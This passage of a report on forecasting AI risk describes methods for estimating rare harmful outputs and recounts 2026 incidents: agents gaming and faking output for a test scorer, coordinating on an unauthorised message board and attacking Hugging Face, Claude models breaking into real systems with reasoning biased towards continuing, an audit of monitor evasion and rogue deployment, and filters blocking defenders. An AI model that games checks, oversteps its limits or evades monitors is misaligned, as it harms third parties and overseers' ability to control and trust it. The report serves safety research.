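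Ten points are very few, and small errors in them lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the worst request in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million requests would fall from 6.5% to about 1.2%. If it were 3 in 10,000, the forecast would rise to about 19%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The team then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and both models before post-training, were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. Computing that probability takes only one pass through the model. The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

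For comparison, the team fitted a bell curve to all the scores in a test set, including the low ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a second experiment, on misaligned choices.

| Quantity | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
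| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The worst-query forecasts for misuse were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. The method is usually informative, but readers can't tell whether a given forecast is one of the useless ones, because the team didn't add uncertainty estimates. Testing with 1,000 requests instead of 100 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

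Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give a developer false confidence. Straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for bell-curve forecasts. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary requests, which are a poor guide to the extremes.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts extended to just 10,000 requests. In some cases, the worst test request failed less than half the time, but the worst later one failed more than half the time. The method predicted this change in 75% of those cases.

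The other experiment tested whether a model would seek power, try to avoid shutdown or copy its own weights elsewhere. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its product. The prompts covered 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, and varied in tone. The model being tested then answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt, 41 about power-seeking and 33 about each of the other two behaviours. A typical question offered a choice between accepting a temporary shutdown and resisting it. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model would pick the misaligned answer.

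The errors for worst-query risk in the table look small partly because an answer in a two-way choice starts out far more likely than a particular harmful sentence. A more useful test is to predict misaligned choices in cases where no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. In those cases, the average error rose to 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. When the team averaged ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

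In this experiment each draw is a system prompt, which may represent a whole product. If a business happens to choose the worst of 90,000 system prompts, all its customers use a model with that tendency. A forecast per system prompt therefore can't be multiplied by the number of messages sent.

### Measuring small probabilities in full answers

Sampling full answers is realistic, but estimating an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of answers to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling, an old technique for studying rare events.

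The team builds an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, computed from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often. Another model judges each answer, and the team weights the harmful ones by how much less likely they are from the original model:

**estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the unsafe version)**

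Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and those answers are on average 5,000 times less likely from the original model. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would usually have produced no harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request in the ordinary, random way, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

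This removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier work, but only for people who have the model's weights. The team also relied on a judge model, which can make mistakes, and tested only single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning before they answer.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a language model is to give rare, extreme responses, without access to its weights. They randomly generate 1,000 prompts of about 40 tokens each, send them to the model, and keep the 100 that produce the most extreme responses. They then make small random changes to those 100 to get 900 more prompts whose responses are at least as extreme. They repeat this with each new set of 1,000 until enough responses pass a chosen limit. To estimate the probability of passing that limit, they take the share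 of the last set that passes it and multiply by one-tenth for each completed round.

The team tested the study's two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for runaway length, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they used three rounds and a final share of 33.5% to estimate a probability of about 3 in 10,000 that a response would reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 requests, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such response. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons on open-weight models, but nobody has checked them for much rarer events.

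The probabilities also apply only to those random prompts, which don't resemble what people type. When the team used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed almost 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues say their numbers aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but forecasting harm requires real requests.

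### Rare kinds of request

Extrapolation works best when the unseen requests are more extreme versions of the tested ones. It can fail badly when deployment contains a kind of request that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined this problem mathematically. They split the error of the straight-line forecast for the highest score, apart from a remainder, into three parts:

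**forecast − actual value = noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds**

Having only ten points always adds some noise, which tends to make forecasts slightly too high under the usual way of estimating how rare each point is. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. Missing kinds of request always make the forecast too low, because the ten points don't reflect them.

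Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one test set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

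In tests by Jones and colleagues, forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. Their result probably differs from the WildChat result because one model, following one set of instructions, wrote all their requests on a given topic. Real traffic is more varied, so the WildChat result is probably the better guide to what would happen at a large provider. A cautious forecaster would treat the straight line as a lower estimate until tests on a provider's own traffic showed otherwise.

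Small changes of wording can also greatly raise a request's elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the elicitation probability of one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19%. The team then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one. The paraphrases were also split at random, so nearly every one in the larger group had another version of the same request in the smaller group.

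Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test set and a large deployment set. They measure how badly a straight line fitted to the test set predicts the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. This training can improve the forecast by making the model fail more often on the test set. In a run without protection against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a harmful output rose from 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets each request change the weights only in the direction that lowers that request's risk of a harmful output.

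In Schwarzer and Niekum's main language-model experiment, the model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, which made the error itself roughly eight times smaller. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error on the toxic WildChat messages by a factor of 3.2 and improved results on 33 of 40 unseen test sets. These results are promising, but they cover models of at most 8 billion weights and risks that show up in the first token of a reply or the score of a simple game. Training against a risk measure can also make it a worse measure, so Schwarzer and Niekum looked for passwords that leaked later in the reply. They found none in 8,064 longer answers from each trained model, compared with 388 before training.

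### Forecasts from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses a more direct way to get the right mix of requests. The researchers replayed real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. They picked conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An older model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast, so the researchers didn't need to extrapolate from a curve. After release, they graded real traffic in the same way and compared the results with the forecast.

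The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecast rates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average. Where a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

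The study's main forecast was for GPT-5.4, and its results were weaker. The simulation was more accurate than simply assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall. It was more accurate mainly when rates changed, including in 8 of the 11 categories where they changed by at least 1.5-fold. Williams and colleagues had revised their simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results.

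The largest forecasting error, 21-fold, was for GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team forecast this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could probably fix much of the problem.

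A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would also find it much harder to detect one made of replayed conversations. This advantage will matter more as models get better at recognising tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

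Simulations that replay conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, yet it would happen a hundred times a day at a billion conversations a day. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias. One could also compute elicitation probabilities on the replayed conversations and extrapolate from the tail, which would keep the realistic mix of requests and also cover failures too rare to appear in the simulation.

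### How many years ahead the forecasts reach

If the number of requests grows as fast as inference capacity, at 3.4x a year, it rises by about 2.7 orders of magnitude in five years and 5.3 in ten. The table also gives the slower growth rate of chip sales and the case in which spending on chips stops rising after 2026.

| Years ahead | Orders of magnitude added at 3.4x a year | At 2.5x a year | With flat spending |
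|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Jones and colleagues tested their method over a little less than three orders of magnitude, from 100 requests to 90,000. A forecast for 2031 has to cover both the gap between the test and today's deployment and the growth in use after that. The tested range would be enough for the growth alone at any of these rates, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses in a single day already takes six orders of magnitude.

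The gap is smaller for a narrow kind of request. Suppose 100,000 of a provider's billion daily requests concern a dangerous topic, and the provider tests 100,000 requests on that topic. Extrapolating by three orders of magnitude would cover 100 million requests, or nearly three years of use at today's volume. After five years of growth at 3.4x a year, the same forecast would cover a little over two days. The provider would have to enlarge its test set almost as fast as its traffic grows, which is feasible if testing remains a small, fixed share of its computing.

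Worst-query risk also becomes less useful at very large volumes, because it can't exceed 100%. Once some request almost always succeeds, the important question is how many such requests people send.

Providers will also replace the tested model many times before 2031. OpenAI's four releases in the simulation study came about two months apart on average. A volume growing at 3.4x a year rises by only about 23% in two months, so growth hardly matters during the life of one model, and a provider can make a new forecast for each release. But a forecast for 2031 requires predicting how failure rates will change over about 30 releases at that pace.

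There is little evidence on how failure rates change from one release to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, rates changed by less than 1.5-fold in nine of the 20 categories, while between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold from a very low base. If each release moved a rate up or down at random by a factor of 1.5, the typical change after 30 releases would be about ninefold in either direction. If each release instead cut the rate by 20%, it would fall about 800-fold, more than enough to offset five years of growth in volume. Four releases are too few to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

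These methods can therefore forecast a particular model's failure rates a few months ahead, with errors of about twofold for common misbehaviour and often tenfold or more for rare misuse. For 2031, forecasters can use them to work out what failure rate a provider would need to reach and to test each new model against it. For 2036 and 2046, the methods can be used to measure progress but give almost no information about what the rates will be.

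The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but attackers change their requests when they are refused. Someone who finds a request with an elicitation probability of 1.7%, the worst of 100,000 in the earlier example, needs about 60 attempts on average to get the harmful answer. As attackers share wording that works, dangerous requests become a larger fraction of the total. How fast this happens depends on how quickly the host responds.

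Failures may also occur together, but the formula for aggregate risk treats every output as independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption when estimating failure rates from repeated answers to one prompt, and warns that shared conditions in the serving system could make the results look more certain than they are. If one failure is expected in 10,000 requests and failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If failures come in bursts of 100 at the same average rate, the chance is only about 1%, but each burst contains 100 failures. A test run on one day, with one version of the surrounding software, could easily miss a burst.

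Long agent runs may be the most important gap in these forecasts, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls and change files or accounts. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, a 500-step run would have about a one-in-2,000 chance of at least one. Real steps aren't independent, since an early mistake can lead to later ones. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to several turns by simulating the user, but they haven't tested it. The main ChatGPT forecasts of Williams and colleagues cover only the next reply.

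Williams and colleagues began to address agents in a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast, so they used another model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. They then tested whether a GPT-5.4-based checker could tell real sessions from simulated ones. The checker mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

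When the team replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions this way, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The experiment used one company's programmers and code, with conditions that a developer can reconstruct unusually well. An agent that negotiates with strangers or manages a bank account depends on people and systems that a simulator would have to invent. Grading may also get harder, because it often relies on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly.

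## Incidents and audits of deployed agents

In 2026 four developers let METR examine the agents working inside their companies. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, later discovered that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. These cases involve real damage rather than test scores, so they are the natural starting point for a forecast of harm from hosted agents. But there are only a few, and nearly all happened in conditions customers never see.

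### METR's audit of four developers

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model at release, so the audit also covered models that might never reach customers.

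METR examined whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR judged what the agents were capable of from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. Where progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs without seeing the source code. They were weak at stealth, which limited how much they could hide.

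To judge agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

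The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned the attempts in private notes, and a model that has to reason in text can't easily plan in private. Monitors that could read those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

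METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second audit for late 2026.

Forecasters can't put this finding straight into the expected-events formula, because "plausibly" isn't a probability. The audit's terms allowed any company to withdraw without the public knowing and to redact private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. These terms probably made the published report somewhat more reassuring than a compulsory audit would have been.

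### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident that followed mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access, but the barriers failed.

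In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

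The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. They then spent days trying to evade a cheating check that they expected the automatic scorer to make. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack grew out of this effort and was mainly a search for information about the scorer. The scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

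The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. At OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, but the company says customer data and products were unaffected. The harm was small compared with the access the agents had, probably because they were only looking for information about a test.

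Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using a language model to sort through its security alerts. It published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff began stopping the test runs that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The incident's quick end fits METR's judgement that agents couldn't yet sustain a large rogue deployment against an active response.

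OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since 12 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this activity later that month. When the agents' traffic caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't know what that team had seen.

Hosted models' safeguards also hindered the response. Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A stricter filter may therefore reduce the number of harmful events while making some of them last longer.

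The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because they come from a copy of the message board. Less is known about the causes. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and studied mostly the week from 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

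OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and four of them hit the same one.

In all six runs, the model had to break into a fictional company as part of an exercise supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

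Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

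In August, while gathering transcripts for a review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed this incident because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

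That result is reassuring, though it depends on how well Claude recognises misbehaviour by other Claude models. In a separate experiment, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### Two cases without a faulty test set-up

Accidental internet access doesn't explain every case. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access on purpose this time, although it was again running without its usual cyber safeguards.

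Agents have also caused harm in ordinary commercial work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. No attacker was involved. For most cloud customers, such accidents are probably a more realistic danger than a swarm of hacking agents.

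### How long incidents stayed hidden

| Event | When it began | When the developer recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May 2026 | 19 to 20 July | About ten weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Nine days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | About seven months |

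Both of Anthropic's delays ended because someone searched for incidents. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have happened but haven't yet led to a claim. They correct for it by working out how long past claims took to arrive. If half of all incidents took more than three months to surface, the true count for the latest quarter would be at least double the reported one. That correction needs a stable pattern of delays, but in 2026 the delays depended on when a company decided to search.

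### Safeguards that weren't running

The 2026 cases suggest that the last factor in the expected-events formula, the share of failures that safeguards miss, has two parts, because a safeguard can fail to recognise a problem or not be running at all:

**share missed = share of uses not covered + share covered × share of failures missed there**

The formula assumes that failures are equally common in covered and uncovered use. Suppose a filter catches 99% of failures in the uses it covers, but 2% of uses bypass it. About 3% of failures then get through, two-thirds of them in uses that bypass the filter. Cutting the filter's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total only to 2.1%.

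The failures of 2026 mostly happened where safeguards were absent. OpenAI had systems that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on the July tests. The company calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of its three main incidents. All these results come from tests run after the incidents, when the companies knew what to look for.

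Gaps in coverage also occur outside cyber tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap, ending in April 2026, that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. Forecasters who assume a provider's published safeguards apply to all its traffic will therefore underestimate the risk, perhaps by a lot.

### Pauses and a shelved release

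The incidents also slowed development for a while. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company restarted testing under stricter rules and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

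In September OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption was probably short.

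Pauses of this length make little difference to a forecast for 2031. Suppose developers lost two months of progress every year. If time horizons otherwise doubled every four months, they would double 12.5 times in five years instead of 15, and end up about a sixth as long. Switching between METR's competing estimates of the doubling time changes the forecast more. Customers can also keep using existing models while training is paused, so the number of uses keeps growing.

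A much worse incident could lead developers or governments to impose a much longer pause. If compute does grow at recent rates until 2036, it is more likely that incidents stayed small, or that nobody with the power to stop development reacted to them. A forecast that combines severe incidents with uninterrupted growth should therefore explain why the incidents didn't slow it.

### What incident databases count

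There are several public lists of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and one kept by the OECD. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches AI conversations that users have shared online for signs of deception or scheming by the AI. Bollinger and colleagues report that the observatory has documented hundreds of incidents.

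A rising total in such a database can have several causes:

**reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes**

Suppose, for illustration, that use grows 3.4-fold in a year, the share of incidents that someone notices rises from 20% to 40%, and the share of noticed incidents that someone publishes rises from 30% to 50%. Reported incidents would grow elevenfold, even though agents had become no more dangerous per use. This effect also occurs in practice. All of Anthropic's incidents came to light within a few weeks of each other, although they had happened over about half a year.

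Incident counts can also understate the problem. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful. If that continues, the share of incidents people notice could fall as agents take over more important work, and a flat count could hide a growing problem.

More testing itself causes more incidents, because a company that runs twice as many hacking exercises has twice as many chances to misconfigure one. Databases would have to separate test incidents from incidents in customers' products before anyone could identify a trend in either.

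They would also need to agree on what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July in a single entry dated 1 September. Anthropic counted the same events as three incidents in six runs. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or 17,000 recorded events. It is best treated as one very large event in the expected-events formula, because the agents were working together and their failures weren't independent.

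### Why nobody can yet calculate a rate per use

Anthropic's searches come closest to providing a rate of break-ins, because the company published how many records it examined. They found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident raised the count to seven, which in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. At a billion uses a day, the first rate would mean more than 42,000 break-ins a day and the second about 15.

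Neither number is a usable forecast. The smaller search covered hacking exercises in which the model might have had internet access, while the larger one included much material in which a break-in was hardly possible. The larger search also counted the logs of an agent's helpers separately, so a transcript is not equivalent to a run. Neither search measured what happens when customers use the models with the normal safeguards on.

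Calculating a proper failure rate requires the number of hours agents worked in a given setting, with known permissions and safeguards, and a search thorough enough to find nearly all the failures. Developers could produce such figures for their own products. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. If developers also published how much their agents were used, outsiders could begin to compare rates from year to year.

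Even perfect records would leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the largest events happen. One attack in a year on the scale of the Hugging Face attack is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. If such attacks became more common in proportion to computing capacity, which might grow 16-fold to 100-fold by 2031, the 2031 rate could be anywhere from one every two or three years to more than 500 a year. The range would be wider still for 2036 and 2046, and the agents would have little in common with those of 2026.

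### A trend, or tests that can be fixed

In its first account of its models' break-ins, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been given a hacking task and false information about their surroundings. Its newest model had behaved best, stopping once it recognised that the target was real. On this view, developers can prevent most such incidents by isolating their tests properly and telling models which systems are off limits.

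Anthropic revised its initial view in a later assessment, for which it reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards interpretations that let it continue.

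The internal model's decision to stop also turned out to be less reassuring, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now describes the incidents as two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that its pre-release tests hadn't indicated misalignment this severe.

Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But a simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems, and 30% is still a high rate for a serious failure.

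OpenAI's evidence is also mixed. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. That suggests training was encouraging the behaviour, and a faulty test set-up can't explain it. But the tests gave agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up, which OpenAI can change.

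The two companies' incidents also differed in ways that matter for the most extreme risks. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale, and more than 7% of the transcripts in the independent investigation contained faked output, most of it aimed at the automatic scorer. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Neither company has reported agents pursuing power for its own sake.

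Correctable mistakes are a strong explanation for these incidents but a weaker reason to expect fewer of them by 2031, because companies will set up far more tests and products as compute grows. Each mistake could also do more damage as agents take on longer tasks. An agent limited to tasks of a few minutes does little with an internet connection that someone left open by mistake, whereas the Claude models in these incidents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run.

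## Security studies: theft, shared outages and the spread of capability beyond the provider

A provider can filter requests, watch its agents and shut them down only while the model runs on servers it controls. It loses that power over a dangerous capability when someone steals the weights, or when another developer publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things:

**time under control = the shorter of (time until theft) and (time until an open-weight model catches up)**

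Public tests now show roughly how fast open-weight models catch up. The evidence on theft consists mostly of experts' judgements.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of protecting model weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. The report defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop.

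| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

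If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer of security, and the layers were independent, an attack would succeed 25% of the time against two layers, 6% against four and 0.4% against eight. An intelligence service with a 90% chance at each layer would get through all eight 43% of the time. The 50% and 90% are invented, and real layers share weaknesses. RAND also warned that strong protection on one route to the weights doesn't make up for weak protection on another. An attacker needs only one forgotten copy, and weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

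Frontier weights take up terabytes, so RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without hurting legitimate use. A rack of chips that writes 400,000 tokens a second sends out about 1.6 megabytes of text a second. At that limit, copying the 500 gigabytes of a model like Kimi K2.6 from the rack would take more than three and a half days, which gives monitors time to notice. But a site with 1,000 such racks sends out 500 gigabytes of legitimate text in about five minutes, so a site-wide limit would do little and the operator would have to limit each rack.

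In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the hardware didn't exist. The experts disagreed about what it would take. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for data centres at that level. It gives builders a target, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such a site.

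### Where developers stand

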